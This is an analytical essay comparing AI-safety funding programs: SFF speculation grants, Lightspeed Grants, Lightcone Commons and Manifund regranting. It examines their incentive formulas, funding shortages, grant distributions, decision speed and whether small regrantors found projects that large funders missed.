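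The next S-process round evaluates each project that received a speculation grant. The software values the granted dollars relative to the best dollar that Tallinn gives in the round, which counts as $1. If the person who made the grant is also a recommender, the software ignores their opinion. Tallinn then chooses a total amount for replenishing budgets, and the software divides it among the grants in proportion to their value:

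settlement = value of this grant × (Tallinn's total ÷ value of all the speculation grants)

new budget = old budget − grant + settlement

In SFF's example, someone with a $200,000 budget makes a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. The grant is valued in the round at $33,000 in these terms, and Tallinn sets the total at three times the combined value of all the grants. The settlement is therefore 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which brings the budget to $249,000.

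With a multiple of three, a grant enlarges the budget if its dollars average more than about 33 cents in value. With a multiple of one, hardly any grant could, because no dollar counts for more than $1. Settlements also depend on how valuable each grant is relative to the others, so if every speculation grant became twice as valuable and Tallinn's total stayed the same, nobody's settlement would change.

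The grantee keeps the money whatever the outcome of the round. If the round ends with a recommendation of $120,000 for a project that has already received $50,000, SFF recommends another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the project gets nothing more, but it doesn't have to return the extra $20,000.

### What the formula encourages

A speculator who wants a bigger budget should find projects that the next round's recommenders will value highly and fund them early, which is a sensible thing to reward. The speculator gains nothing by spending slowly, and a poor grant reduces their future influence. Because the next round's recommenders judge the grants, nobody has to wait years to find out whether the research worked.

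But the formula measures agreement with the recommenders, who may be wrong, and it doesn't subtract what would have happened without the grant. Suppose a well-known organisation is certain to get money in the next round. A speculator who funds it three months early will probably get a good settlement, though the grant changed only the timing. A speculator who finds an unknown student gets no extra credit for the discovery, and the grant may even shrink the speculator's budget if their opinion of the student depends on information the recommenders can't see.

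The settlement also grows with the size of the grant, while the work of judging a project often doesn't. A $5,000 grant of the same quality as the one in SFF's example would add $4,900 to the budget instead of $49,000.

SFF tells speculators that they may fund things the S-process is unlikely to value, and they don't personally lose money if they do. So each speculator's incentive to match the recommenders' taste may be weak. The effect on the group is harder to avoid, because over several rounds the budgets move towards speculators who share that taste.

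Speculators don't seem to have been very cautious. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed about $3.7 million in speculation grants in its announcement for the second half of 2023. About $1.7 million of this exceeded what SFF's recommenders and Lightspeed's evaluators together would have given the same projects from the money the speculation grants counted against. Not all of that excess reflects disagreement about quality, since the recommenders had less reason to fund a project that already had money from elsewhere. But speculators who were mainly trying to predict the round's results would probably have come closer to those amounts.

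SFF has since begun requiring applicants to get a speculation grant if they want guaranteed consideration in the main round, so even people who can wait for their money have to ask for a fast grant. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 SFF also stopped speculators from funding advocacy organisations. He said about 25 organisations had expected such grants, and guessed that the change had delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding. Speculators don't need each other's approval to make grants, but SFF can change which projects they are allowed to fund.

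The dispute finally pushed Habryka to build Lightcone Commons, which uses a simpler rule for its fast grants. If someone grants a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into that person's budget. This reimburses a good grant in full without making the budget grow automatically. The platform encourages funders to add more for outstanding grants and to repay part of the cost of near misses. It also splits shared costs in proportion to budgets, so if Ana's budget were twice Ben's, she would pay two-thirds of the cost of a project they both wanted to fund.

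### Was money or time scarce?

Habryka went through Lightspeed's applications and found $15 million to $20 million in grants that he would have made by the standards he had used at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). He guessed that he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

| | Amount | Share of default requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests at their maximum size | $350 million | |
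| Requests at their default size | $150 million | 100% |
| Grants that met Habryka's usual standard | $15–20 million | 10–13% |
| Further grants he might have found | $5–10 million | 3–7% |
| Recommended by Lightspeed | $9.6 million | 6% |
| Announced budget | $5 million | 3% |

Most applicants would have been disappointed even if Lightspeed had had much more money, because funding everything on Habryka's list would still have left at least 87% of the default amount unfunded. But for the projects he thought good enough, the main shortage was money. Lightspeed's total could have covered only about half to two-thirds of the grants he had already found, so finding more would only have made the list longer.

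Lightspeed's use of additional money points the same way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed Lightspeed's recommendations in two tranches, totaling about $5.7 million and $3.9 million. Of the 95 recipients, 27 appeared only in the second tranche, which fits Habryka's later recollection that Lightspeed received extra money and reversed some rejections. Lightspeed could spend about 70% more without asking for new applications. This doesn't prove that the additional grants met Habryka's standard, because the S-process can always spend more by moving further down the evaluators' lists. But someone in the process must have thought the grants were worth making.

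The $9.6 million slightly overstates what Lightspeed added, because speculation grants had already covered about $450,000 of it, for four recipients. Since Tallinn was the main donor to both rounds, SFF also took Lightspeed's amounts into account when it set its own. If an organisation applied to both, a Lightspeed grant could reduce its SFF funding by the same amount. This probably affected few projects, since SFF's recommenders gave money to only 11 of Lightspeed's 95 recipients.

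The other evaluators were free to disagree with Habryka, which makes the comparison rougher. If they spent half of the $9.6 million on projects he wouldn't have chosen, then $10 million to $15 million of his own list went unfunded, rather than $5 million to $10 million. Evaluators with higher standards, though, might have seen a much smaller funding shortage. Habryka's standard also came partly from a time when funders had more money. In SFF's 2021 round, which distributed a similar amount, one recommender thought that any single recommender, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good projects. By 2023 the LTFF was holding back grants that met its own standard. So Lightspeed's shortage was probably real, but its size depends on whose judgment one uses.

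Time still mattered, because a funder that can afford only half of its good options needs to know which half is better. If Habryka's guess was right, he had missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the good opportunities by dollar value, and some of those might have deserved money more than the projects that got it. An evaluator who spent just five minutes on each of 600 applications would have needed 50 hours.

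SFF had a similar problem in 2026 with a third as many applications. It asked recommenders to spend 30 hours skimming about 200 proposals and forming opinions on at least 50. Mowshowitz spent more time than that and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. He would also happily have given away far more money than the round had.

Lightcone Commons no longer requires every evaluator to review every application. Its staff read and rate the applications first, and evaluators can then keep to the fields they know. This should save a lot of time, but it gives the staff's first impression more influence. When the platform launched, a commenter asked whether the ratings would end up directing where the money went.

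## What did the two programs fund?

By July 2026, Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, to 201 projects. There are more grants than projects because regrantors often add to each other's offers, and sometimes to their own. AI Digest, a site with interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI, received seven grants in the 2025 cycle. Four of them were instalments from Joel Becker totalling $72,000.

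That cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Manifund's public ledger lists the date, regrantor and amount of every grant in it, with most amounts rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

### A few large grants and many small ones

The cycle's 146 grants totaled $1.98 million and went to 88 projects. The mean grant was about $13,600, but the median was about $6,500. Nearly half of the grants (72) were for $5,000 or less and together made up 9% of the money. The ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43%.

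Eight projects received $1.11 million between them, or 56% of the total:

| Project | What it does | Regranted | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Studies how to handle a transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research | New AI safety research group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong and a conference venue | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | Helps newcomers publish AI safety research | $115,000 | 4 |
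| A feature film | Tells a cautionary tale about humans slowly losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest | Explains and demonstrates AI online | $97,000 | 4 |
| Acausal research | Studies how AI systems might coordinate with agents they can't affect or contact | $80,000 | 3 |
| Asterisk fellowship | Supports new bloggers on AI | $70,000 | 2 |

A single regrantor can fund a project, but of these eight, only Lyptus had just one backer. Across the whole cycle, 25 of the 88 projects had at least two regrantors, and those 25 received about 64% of the money. These figures overstate how much regrantors agreed, because the second backer often gave very little. For example, Gavin Leech gave the film $97,000 and Austin Chen added $3,000. Regrantors could also read each other's reasons before giving, so Forethought's five backers didn't make five independent judgments.

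### Different ways to spend a budget

Some regrantors made dozens of small grants, while others picked two or three projects and stopped.

| Regrantor | Grants | Total | Median grant | Most given to one project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | 38 | $215,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Austin Chen | 30 | $92,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Neel Nanda | 22 | $450,000 | $8,000 | $200,000 |
| Joel Becker | 11 | $351,000 | $32,000 | $150,000 |
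| Gavin Leech | 9 | $168,000 | $10,000 | $97,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | 2 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Kidd and Chen made 47% of the cycle's grants with 15% of its money. As Manifund's founder, Chen also had a reason to give small amounts early. His first $3,000 for the film was an "initial offer", meant partly to show support. Most of Nanda's grants were under $10,000, but he gave Forethought $200,000 in a single grant.

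Bates split her budget evenly between Forethought and Lightcone. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of his $120,000 to Apart. These are sensible ways for a busy person to give, but an ordinary donor might do much the same. A regrantor who gives $50,000 to a well-known organisation may be using good judgment but no private knowledge.

### What kinds of work

Manifund doesn't sort the 2025 grants by type, so the table below groups them by what each project is meant to produce, based on its title and any description on the ledger. Each project's full funding counts toward only one group. Work that improves or tests AI systems counts as technical research, software for other researchers counts as a tool, and anything with no stated connection to AI counts as outside AI.

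| Kind of work | Projects | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 27 | $525,000 | 26% |
| Strategy, governance and conceptual research | 5 | $477,000 | 24% |
| Field-building, such as training, events and advice to donors | 12 | $371,000 | 19% |
| Media and public persuasion | 11 | $344,000 | 17% |
| Software tools | 7 | $99,000 | 5% |
| Outside AI | 17 | $87,000 | 4% |
| Travel and career support | 9 | $81,000 | 4% |

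Some of these classifications are debatable. The acausal research counts as conceptual here, but moving its $80,000 to technical research would raise that category to 31% and lower strategy to 20%. AI Digest is listed under media, although Becker funded it partly because it tests AI systems in more realistic settings than standard benchmarks do. The strategy total also depends heavily on Forethought, without which it would be only $112,000.

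The projects were distributed across areas rather differently from the money. There were as many projects outside AI as in strategy and field-building combined, but they received very little money. The largest grant among them, $20,000, went to a YouTube channel about progress studies, the study of what makes societies richer and more capable. Technical research had the most projects, and none except Lyptus received more than $41,000.

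Some regrants for travel were so small that a foundation could easily have spent more on reviewing the application. Seven projects in this group paid for trips or conference expenses, at a combined cost of about $10,500. Kidd gave $502 for a researcher to travel from China to ControlConf, a conference on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, and $600 towards presenting a poster in Tokyo.

Other small grants were odder. Four regrantors, including Chen and Leech, gave a total of $1,150 to a pilot experiment on whether orexin, a brain chemical involved in wakefulness, could reduce people's need for sleep. Kidd and Chen gave $10,000 to an AI safety musical. Becker and Chen gave $21,000 to someone who goes by "thebes" for a grant titled "model tinkering".

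### Had the money moved to established organisations?

Regranting was already concentrated in 2023, probably more than in 2025. Manifund's 2023 review reports $2.01 million in grants to 54 projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner directed $400,000 to computing costs for research that Ethan Perez was supervising. He sent it in two halves, the second after two months because he liked the progress and the team needed more. Apollo Research received $335,000 and Timaeus $143,000, according to Manifund's 2026 fundraising post. Together with Tristan Hume's $150,000 for the training program MATS, these amounts make up about 51% of the year's total, compared with 39% for the top four in the 2025 cycle.

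Between 2023 and 2025, funding shifted modestly towards organisations that were already running. Apollo, which was about three months old when its first regrant arrived, and Timaeus, which was just starting, together received 24% of the 2023 money. The newcomers among the eight largest projects of 2025 were Lyptus, the film, the acausal research and the Asterisk fellowship, which together received 20% of that year's money. Of the more established recipients, MATS and the research by MATS scholars that Aschenbrenner funded received 27% of the 2023 total, while Forethought, Lightcone, Apart and AI Digest received 36% of the 2025 total. The shift would be larger if the Asterisk fellowship were counted as an existing magazine's project.

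Much of the shift happened between December 2025 and February 2026, when regrantors gave $731,000, two-thirds of it to Forethought and Lightcone. Marius Hobbhahn spent about half of his remaining budget on Lightcone, though he said he hadn't planned to. He had wanted to support individuals who study scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

When Manifund announced the 2025 program, it suggested leaving organisations' yearly planning to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which are slower but have much more money. Forethought and Lightcone were already getting some of that money. SFF recommended $103,000 for Forethought and at least $661,000 for Lightcone in its 2025 round, and more than $3 million for Lightcone in 2026. Several regrantors argued that Lightcone had trouble raising money from the usual sources, so the Manifund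 grants may still have been useful, but they weren't seed funding.

The type of work funded changed more clearly. In its 2023 review, Manifund classified $1.57 million, about three-quarters of what it sent to projects that year, as technical AI safety. In the 2025 cycle, technical research and tools received 31%. The categories don't match exactly, because Manifund allowed one project to count under several causes and may well have counted MATS as technical. But even if all the field-building money in 2025 counted as technical, the technical share would be only about half.

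This is probably partly because different people held the budgets. Aschenbrenner, Hume, Evan Hubinger, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who had the large budgets in 2023, made no grants in the 2025 cycle. But that can't fully explain it. Nanda leads an interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, yet only about a quarter of his money went to technical research and tools. He gave more than that to Forethought alone, and another $110,000 to the blogging fellowship and to advice for philanthropists.

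Less information is available about the 2024 grants. In January, Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants for about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other fields. The questions became WMDP, a standard test of whether researchers can make an AI model forget such knowledge. Becker and Hubinger gave $38,000 over 2023 and 2024 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that was then run part-time on $35,000 a year. Both grants fit the original idea of regranting well, but Manifund chose them as examples of success. The grants it describes individually account for less than half of the $3.1 million regranted in 2023 and 2024, and the others may be quite different.

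Some small grants led to later ones for the same work. In 2023, for example, Marcus Abramovitch gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who used part of it to release SAE Lens, a software library for interpretability research. Two years later, Nanda gave $7,000 to support the library and other projects by the same team. In October 2023, Becker regranted $7,200 to Rob Long for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, so that Long could put off applying for jobs.

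### Who received Lightspeed's money

Lightspeed didn't publish its own list of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included them, at Jaan Tallinn's request, in a separate column of its announcement for the second half of 2023. Lightspeed's organisers thought they should have published a list themselves, but considered it less urgent after that.

Lightspeed's single round was similar in breadth to Manifund's 2025 cycle, with nearly five times as much money:

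| | Manifund, 2025 cycle | Lightspeed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 88 | 95 |
| Total | $1.98 million | $9.62 million |
| Mean per recipient | $22,500 | $101,000 |
| Median per recipient | $7,500 | $55,000 |
| Share of the eight largest | 56% | 32% |

Lightspeed spread its money more evenly, perhaps partly because its evaluators' value curves slope downward, so money eventually goes to other projects. Nothing in Manifund's system discourages five people from all funding Forethought. Lightspeed's $5,000 minimum also excluded most small requests, such as one for a plane ticket, although two recipients received only $1,000 each.

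The largest recommendations were $493,000 for Orthogonal, an alignment research group, and $473,000 for Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI. MATS would rank first if its two entries were combined, with a total of $580,000. Next come a project on AI safety litigation ($404,000) and Palisade Research ($402,000), which studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems. Three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism received $405,000 in total. Lightspeed also recommended $198,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which would then choose its own grantees.

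The three CEA teams got all their money from Lightspeed's second tranche, the extra money that arrived after its first decisions. About half of that tranche went to recipients who had received nothing in the first, and the other half increased earlier grants.

Although the two programs made decisions differently, they funded many of the same recipients. In 2023 both funded Apollo, Timaeus, MATS, the cavity-prevention company Lantern Bioworks and Holly Elmore's campaign for an AI moratorium. Lightspeed's $52,000 for "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" probably went to Joseph Bloom as well. Arb Research, which Leech co-founded, received $134,000 from Lightspeed two years before Leech became a regrantor.

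The programs' operators also dealt with each other. In 2023, Manifund asked Lightspeed for money for its regranting program and didn't get it. That year Manifund also lent Lightcone $300,000 to cover a temporary cash shortage. Tallinn supported both sides. His post *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) puts his giving that year at $44 million. A commenter's list of the ten largest gifts includes $1.73 million for Lightcone and $1.24 million for Manifold for Charity, the nonprofit set up by the company Manifund grew out of. The smallest gift on the list was $909,000, which was larger than any Lightspeed grant.

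### What the records leave out

For 27 of Lightspeed's recipients, SFF's table names an organisation and gives the purpose as general support. The other 68, who received $4.7 million in total, have only a short label, and their purpose is still listed as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". Most of the labels combine a surname with a topic, as in "Farnik Interpretability". In "Short Women in AI Safety", which received $52,400, Short is presumably the applicant's surname. Three entries, for work on "paradigms", a stimulant and vegan nutrition, carry the name Van Nostrand and total $102,000. If they belong to Elizabeth Van Nostrand, she later sought much less money, as *5 homegrown EA projects seeking small donors* lists her as halfway to a $2,600 goal on Manifund's site.

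Sorting Lightspeed's grants by kind of work, as one can for Manifund, would be mostly guesswork. General support for an organisation like FAR.AI could pay for research or events, and nearly half of the money has no stated purpose. The labels therefore don't show whether Lightspeed favoured technical research or advocacy.

The column also covers only Tallinn's money. He was Lightspeed's largest funder but may not have been its only one, so grants from other donors could be missing. SFF doesn't mark which recipients had asked for a fast decision. It also doesn't say which evaluator liked a project or why, and without the reasons it is hard to learn from a grant that turned out badly. About 500 of the 600 requests aren't listed anywhere, so an outsider can't judge whether Lightspeed chose well among the proposals it received.

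Manifund's record is much better, though it covers amounts more completely than reasons. The ledger includes a quoted reason for 19 of the 25 regrantor contributions to the eight largest projects of the 2025 cycle. The six without one include Lauren Mangla's $30,000 for the acausal research.

The ledger can also make a project look more dependent on regrantors than it was. It lists Forethought as having received $365,000 from regrantors and $365,000 "raised overall", but the second figure leaves out $103,000 from SFF, apparently because that money didn't come through Manifund. To know what share of a project's budget a regrant covered, one would have to ask the project.

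## How fast were the decisions and payments?

Both founders complained that applicants waited too long, so speed is a fair test of their programs. An applicant spends some hours on a proposal, then waits for someone to commit money, for the final decision and for the payment. Funders measure the wait from different starting points. Manifund counts from a regrantor's recommendation, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) counted from the application, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) plans its rounds from the deadline. Someone who applies to SFF a day late has to wait for the next round, and no published figure includes that extra time.

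### Did Lightspeed meet its deadlines?

Lightspeed took applications from about June 6 to July 6, 2023. It had promised to answer venture grant applicants within 14 days and everyone else within 60 days, around the start of August. A commenter asked why anyone should believe this when effective altruism organisations so often missed their deadlines. Habryka called the criticism fair but was confident about August, because the evaluation was built around that date. He also expected to meet the 14-day promise, but warned that this might mean rejecting a lot of people. A member of the LessWrong team suggested the name "Quite Fast Grants" instead, because they thought "Lightspeed" implied money within about 24 hours.

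On July 29, Lightspeed emailed the 200 or more applicants who had chosen to be considered for both a venture grant and the main round. It told them that venture granting was over, that they would probably get a decision on August 14, and that the money would go out by the end of the month.

Whether August 14 was late depends on when someone applied. A person who applied on the last day would have waited 39 days, and one who applied on the first day about 69. Lightspeed sent some emails sooner, including one on August 8 to an applicant who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria. That email bounced, and the applicant heard nothing for months, until a comment on the launch post prompted Habryka to check the records and apologise.

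In a later EA Forum discussion, JJ Hepburn remembered Lightspeed's decisions taking "much longer than expected", though still pretty quick overall. Hepburn praised Lightspeed for giving a clear date and communicating well, but thought lateness mattered more than the total wait, because the problem for applicants was uncertainty. Habryka replied that Lightspeed had kept to its timelines or only mildly extended them. He recalled telling everyone within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant, and announcing the main decisions at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

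The dates mostly support Habryka on the main round, which seems to have run one or two weeks late. His memory of the venture grants is harder to reconcile with the July 29 email. Anyone who applied at the deadline should have had a fast answer by July 20, yet nine days later Lightspeed was still telling people that venture granting had ended. It may have sent them an earlier message, but the email reads as though it was telling them for the first time.

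The August decisions also were not final, because extra money arrived later. By the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures, only 17 of the 95 recipients ended up with exactly what they had been offered in the first tranche, while 51 got more and 27 had at first been offered nothing. A late grant is still welcome, but it is less useful to someone who has already made other plans.

Lightspeed's successor, Lightcone Commons, is slower. It set an application deadline of August 22, 2026, for its first round and promised recommendations by October 22, after which funders have two months to pay. A project that applied on the last day could therefore wait four months for its money, about twice as long as Lightspeed had planned. This is probably partly because the platform has more funders to coordinate. Each must approve the final allocation, and whenever one makes a change, the others can respond.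 Lightcone bars funders who don't pay on time from future rounds. The platform also makes fast grants, which don't have to wait for a round to end.

### How long did Manifund's grantees wait?

Manifund wrote in 2025 that it can, when necessary, get money into a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. This is plausible, since only a legal check, an agreement and a bank transfer remain. But the week doesn't include the time it takes to interest a regrantor, which has no upper limit. It also doesn't include the time it takes a project to reach its minimum funding, which held up Marcus Abramovitch's offer to Joseph Bloom for about a month.

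Manifund's public ledger gives the month of each regrant but not when the proposal went up or when the grantee was paid. It is more useful for seeing how quickly other regrantors joined the first one, as they did for 25 projects in the 2025 cycle:

| Time between first and last regrant | Projects |
|---|---|
| Same calendar month | 17 |
| Neighbouring months | 3 |
| Three months or more | 5 |

The five slower projects include Lightcone Infrastructure and AI Digest, which received more money for work already under way. A project on AI scams that target older people started more gradually, with $4,000 from Neel Nanda in June 2025, another $1,000 from him in July, and $10,000 from Abramovitch in September.

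So donor chicken doesn't seem to have delayed most of these projects for long once someone had made an offer. But if the ledger records when Manifund approved a grant rather than when the regrantor offered it, offers made weeks apart could appear in the same month. The ledger also leaves out every proposal that no regrantor funded, including any whose applicants gave up waiting.

Some money arrived close to a deadline. Apart Research warned on its project page that its funding would end in June 2025, and four regrantors gave it $115,000 that month. In April 2026, Joel Becker made two grants to Lyptus Research, for $50,000 and $100,000, under the title "Bridge Funding".

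The best testimony for Manifund's speed in 2023 came from Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the LTFF, a competing funder, who told donors that Manifund was probably faster than the LTFF and that they might want to give to it.

### How slow were the other funders?

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives the LTFF's median response time as 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean of 54 days covers the fund's whole history, so the gap between the two figures isn't a reliable measure of how many applicants waited a very long time. The fund's managers generally worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week. When it switched from three rounds a year to rolling applications, they had to track many separate deadlines instead of setting aside a few busy weeks. The chair also became a bottleneck because they had to assign applications and give second opinions.

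Lack of money made the delays worse, because putting grants on hold and looking for other funders took time. Manifund's regrantors had new budgets and no backlog, so some of their speed advantage in 2023 probably came from having money to spend rather than from making decisions individually.

The LTFF promised on its website to answer applicants within eight weeks, and typically within four. The median applicant heard back almost exactly on time, but some replies came late. One commenter with experience of conventional fundraising guessed that most foundations take three to six months, which would make even the LTFF's slower replies fairly ordinary.

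EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, later reported better turnaround times for all its funds combined. Applications from the previous 90 days had a median turnaround of 20 days and a mean of 25. The 90-day window makes turnaround look faster than it was, because it leaves out any wait longer than 90 days. In 2025 EA Funds told applicants that it usually made grants within 21 days. The LTFF closed in 2026, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, hasn't promised a response time. EA Funds expects the new fund to be slower at first and plans to publish measured times, starting with a report due by the end of 2026.

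Main rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) take much longer and seem to have slowed down. In 2024 Manifund waited about five months for SFF to decide on a $90,000 grant, compared with two or three months in earlier years. SFF now says a round takes six to eight months. Its 2026 main round had an April 22 deadline, with recommendations planned for September and payment expected by the end of the year. Applicants to its climate change round, which closed on June 10, may not get their money until March 2027.

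But most applicants in an SFF round don't have to wait that long for their first money. Over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant. Most organisations get this money within a month of approval, and the slower round then determines whether they get more. Approval can take as little as a week, but SFF sets no limit on how long it can take.

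In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for a short expression of interest and aimed to answer within three weeks, with most applicants hearing within one. Applicants invited to send a full proposal would hear within another three weeks whether the funder would begin an investigation, which was the main assessment. In an older description of the process, Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, warned that complicated projects could take six to nine months or more, though approval after an investigation often took only one or two weeks. For Coefficient Giving's technical safety call, the listing site Granted AI gives two weeks for a first reply and about two more months for a decision.

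| Funder | Wait for a decision | Wait for the money | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, 2023 | About 5 weeks after the deadline | About 8 weeks after the deadline | Dates given to applicants |
| LTFF, 2022–2023 | Median of 29 days after applying | — | Measured |
| Manifund, 2025 | No fixed time | Under a week after a recommendation, when necessary | Manifund's claim |
| SFF speculation grants, 2025–2026 | A week or more | Usually within a month of approval | SFF's guidance |
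| SFF main round, 2026 | 4 to 5 months after the deadline | Up to 8 months after the deadline | Plan |
| Coefficient Giving's AI governance call | Up to 6 weeks of screening, then an investigation | — | Target |
| Lightcone Commons, 2026 | 2 months after the deadline | Up to 4 months after the deadline | Plan |

Only the LTFF's figure is a measurement across many applications, so the table can't show exactly how much faster the two programs were. Lightspeed was clearly faster than SFF's recent rounds, but for a typical applicant it was probably no faster than the LTFF, which it was partly meant to improve on. Manifund can pay faster than any of the other three once a regrantor has decided.

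Large funders can also move faster than their reputation suggests. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker guessed that the team would have taken much less than three months to decide on Gavin Leech's survey, especially if he had said it was urgent. Chen replied that he had read "3 months or less" on funders' pages as "about 3 months". If other people read it the same way, some may never apply.

By 2026, Manifund was no longer unusual in offering small grants quickly. Chen himself recommended two other fast funders, BlueDot's Rapid Grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

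### The applicant's own hours

If Lightspeed's form took the one or two hours that Habryka intended, applicants spent roughly 600 to 1,200 hours on it in total, mostly on applications that were not funded. Coefficient Giving suggested spending an hour on the expression of interest and expected the full proposal to take another two to six. Its process therefore takes more time for applicants who are funded but less for those rejected early. Its estimates are for applicants who already have a plan, and they exclude time spent answering an investigator's questions.

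Small projects can lose more time if they have to apply to several funders. Coefficient Giving preferred that projects costing less than $200,000 a year apply elsewhere first, and invited them to apply if they were turned down. Each rejection adds another wait, and perhaps another form. SFF applicants who need money quickly can request a speculation grant, but they still have to complete the full application.

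Sharing applications would reduce this work. Lightcone Commons has imported proposals from Manifund and the LTFF, so several funders can read the same text. *Closing the LTFF* reports that almost all of the LTFF's applications were imported where applicants had given permission.

### When does speed change the outcome?

Speed matters most when applicants would have to commit to something else before hearing back. That was true of Braden Leach, whose offer from a law firm was about to expire, and of Rob Long, who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. In a report that Manifund quotes, Long later described Becker's $7,200 grant as "absolutely clutch". Long might have found another way to do the research, but the same money would probably have helped him much less after he had started a new job.

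Waiting for a decision can hurt applicants even before their deadline passes. A psychotherapist who applied to EA Funds on October 20 needed an answer by November 24. Therapists can't suddenly drop their clients, so the applicant stopped taking new ones in advance. The deadline passed without a decision and, by the applicant's account, the fund then missed two more dates it had promised. A faster answer would have helped, but so would a warning that the decision might take until January. This is a good reason to judge funders by how late they are, as Hepburn does, as well as by how long they take.

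In other cases, a faster decision only lets the project start sooner. Chen points out that this is valuable too, because a grantee who hears a month sooner can often start hiring a month sooner. The size of the benefit depends on the project. Suppose each month of delay makes a project 1% less valuable. If the project is certain to go ahead, a three-month wait reduces its value by about 3%. If there is also a 20% chance that the founder abandons it for another job during the wait, the expected loss is about 22%. A fast funder whose choices were 10% worse than a slow funder's would do better than the slow funder only in the second case.

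Many regrants look more like the first case. In Manifund's 2025 cycle, about $290,000, or 15% of the money, went to projects whose titles or descriptions mention bridge funding, funding about to run out or travel to an upcoming event. Others surely had deadlines that don't show up in a title, as Long's did. But an organisation that can raise $365,000 from five regrantors in one month, as Forethought did, is less likely to shut down while it waits for a slower funder. In November 2025, Ryan Kidd made a $1,000 grant for presenting a poster at a workshop. Its title begins with "Retroactive", so the grant couldn't have affected whether the project happened.

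## Did small budgets find projects that large funders missed?

A fast grant achieves little if someone else would have paid for the same work. Small budgets were meant to fund projects that large funders overlooked, and in a few cases they did. But in most of Manifund's best-known cases, another funder already knew about the project or found it at about the same time. In those cases, the regrantor often contributed a quick decision about a small sum.

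### What "missed" could mean

A large funder might miss a project because its staff never heard of it. The best evidence would be those staff saying so, especially if they funded the project once they found out. Regranting should be most useful in these cases, because regrantors know people the funder doesn't.

The funder might also have looked at the project and turned it down. A rejection letter would prove that, but not that the funder was wrong. Regrantors who fund projects that other funders rejected face adverse selection, because the better projects have already found money and those still looking tend to be worse than average. Neel Nanda considered this before funding the Asterisk blogging fellowship. According to a comment in Manifund's ledger, he thought the fellowship had "fallen through the cracks", so adverse selection wasn't a concern.

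Some projects can't get money from a large funder for reasons that have little to do with quality. A foundation may avoid a politically sensitive subject or a controversial grantee, and some grantees can't accept a particular funder's money. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* quotes Adam Gleave as saying that SaferAI, a French group working on AI risk management, couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy. A stated policy would be good evidence of such a barrier, as would a foundation employee who likes a project that the foundation won't fund.

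Finally, a large funder might support the same project later, which the grant dates would show. In that case, the regrant got the project its money sooner. That can be valuable, but it is a smaller achievement than funding a project nobody else ever would have.

In a note on Richardson's review, Austin Chen wrote that regrants should resemble angel investments in undervalued people and projects, in contrast to top-ups for organisations whose quality other funders already recognise.

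### Manifund's best-known cases

Leaving aside Timaeus, these are the successes that Manifund cites most often:

| Project | Regrant | Earlier money | Later money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | $37,000 or $38,000, 2023–2024, from Joel Becker and Evan Hubinger | Emergent Ventures grant in 2019, subscriptions | Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving |
| Robert Long | $7,200, October 2023, from Becker | Fellowship at the Center for AI Safety | Over $2 million for Eleos AI, which Long founded |
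| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023, from Chen | None known | About $25,000 from another funder soon afterwards, then several larger funders |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000, July 2023, from Marcus Abramovitch | Not stated | Probably $52,000 from Lightspeed |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024, from Dan Hendrycks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August–December 2023, from Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch | About $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF | SFF and others |
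| Shallow review of AI safety | $9,000, 2024, from Nanda and Ryan Kidd | Not stated | $5,000 from Open Philanthropy, $12,000 from other donors |

ChinaTalk is the best-documented case, because Becker explained the decision at length in the comments under ChinaTalk's *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*. Becker was a regular listener and couldn't understand why such a good source on China ran on $35,000 a year. Some possible explanations would have counted against a grant, such as that its founder, Jordan Schneider, only seemed like an expert to a novice, or that the podcast took very little work.

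A call with Schneider resolved most of these doubts. Becker heard that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants of that size. Other philanthropists were nervous about China, partly for political reasons, and Schneider had only just started looking for grants. Becker then consulted two trusted people, one of them a China expert who had once been mildly sceptical of Schneider's technical knowledge, and both were in favour.

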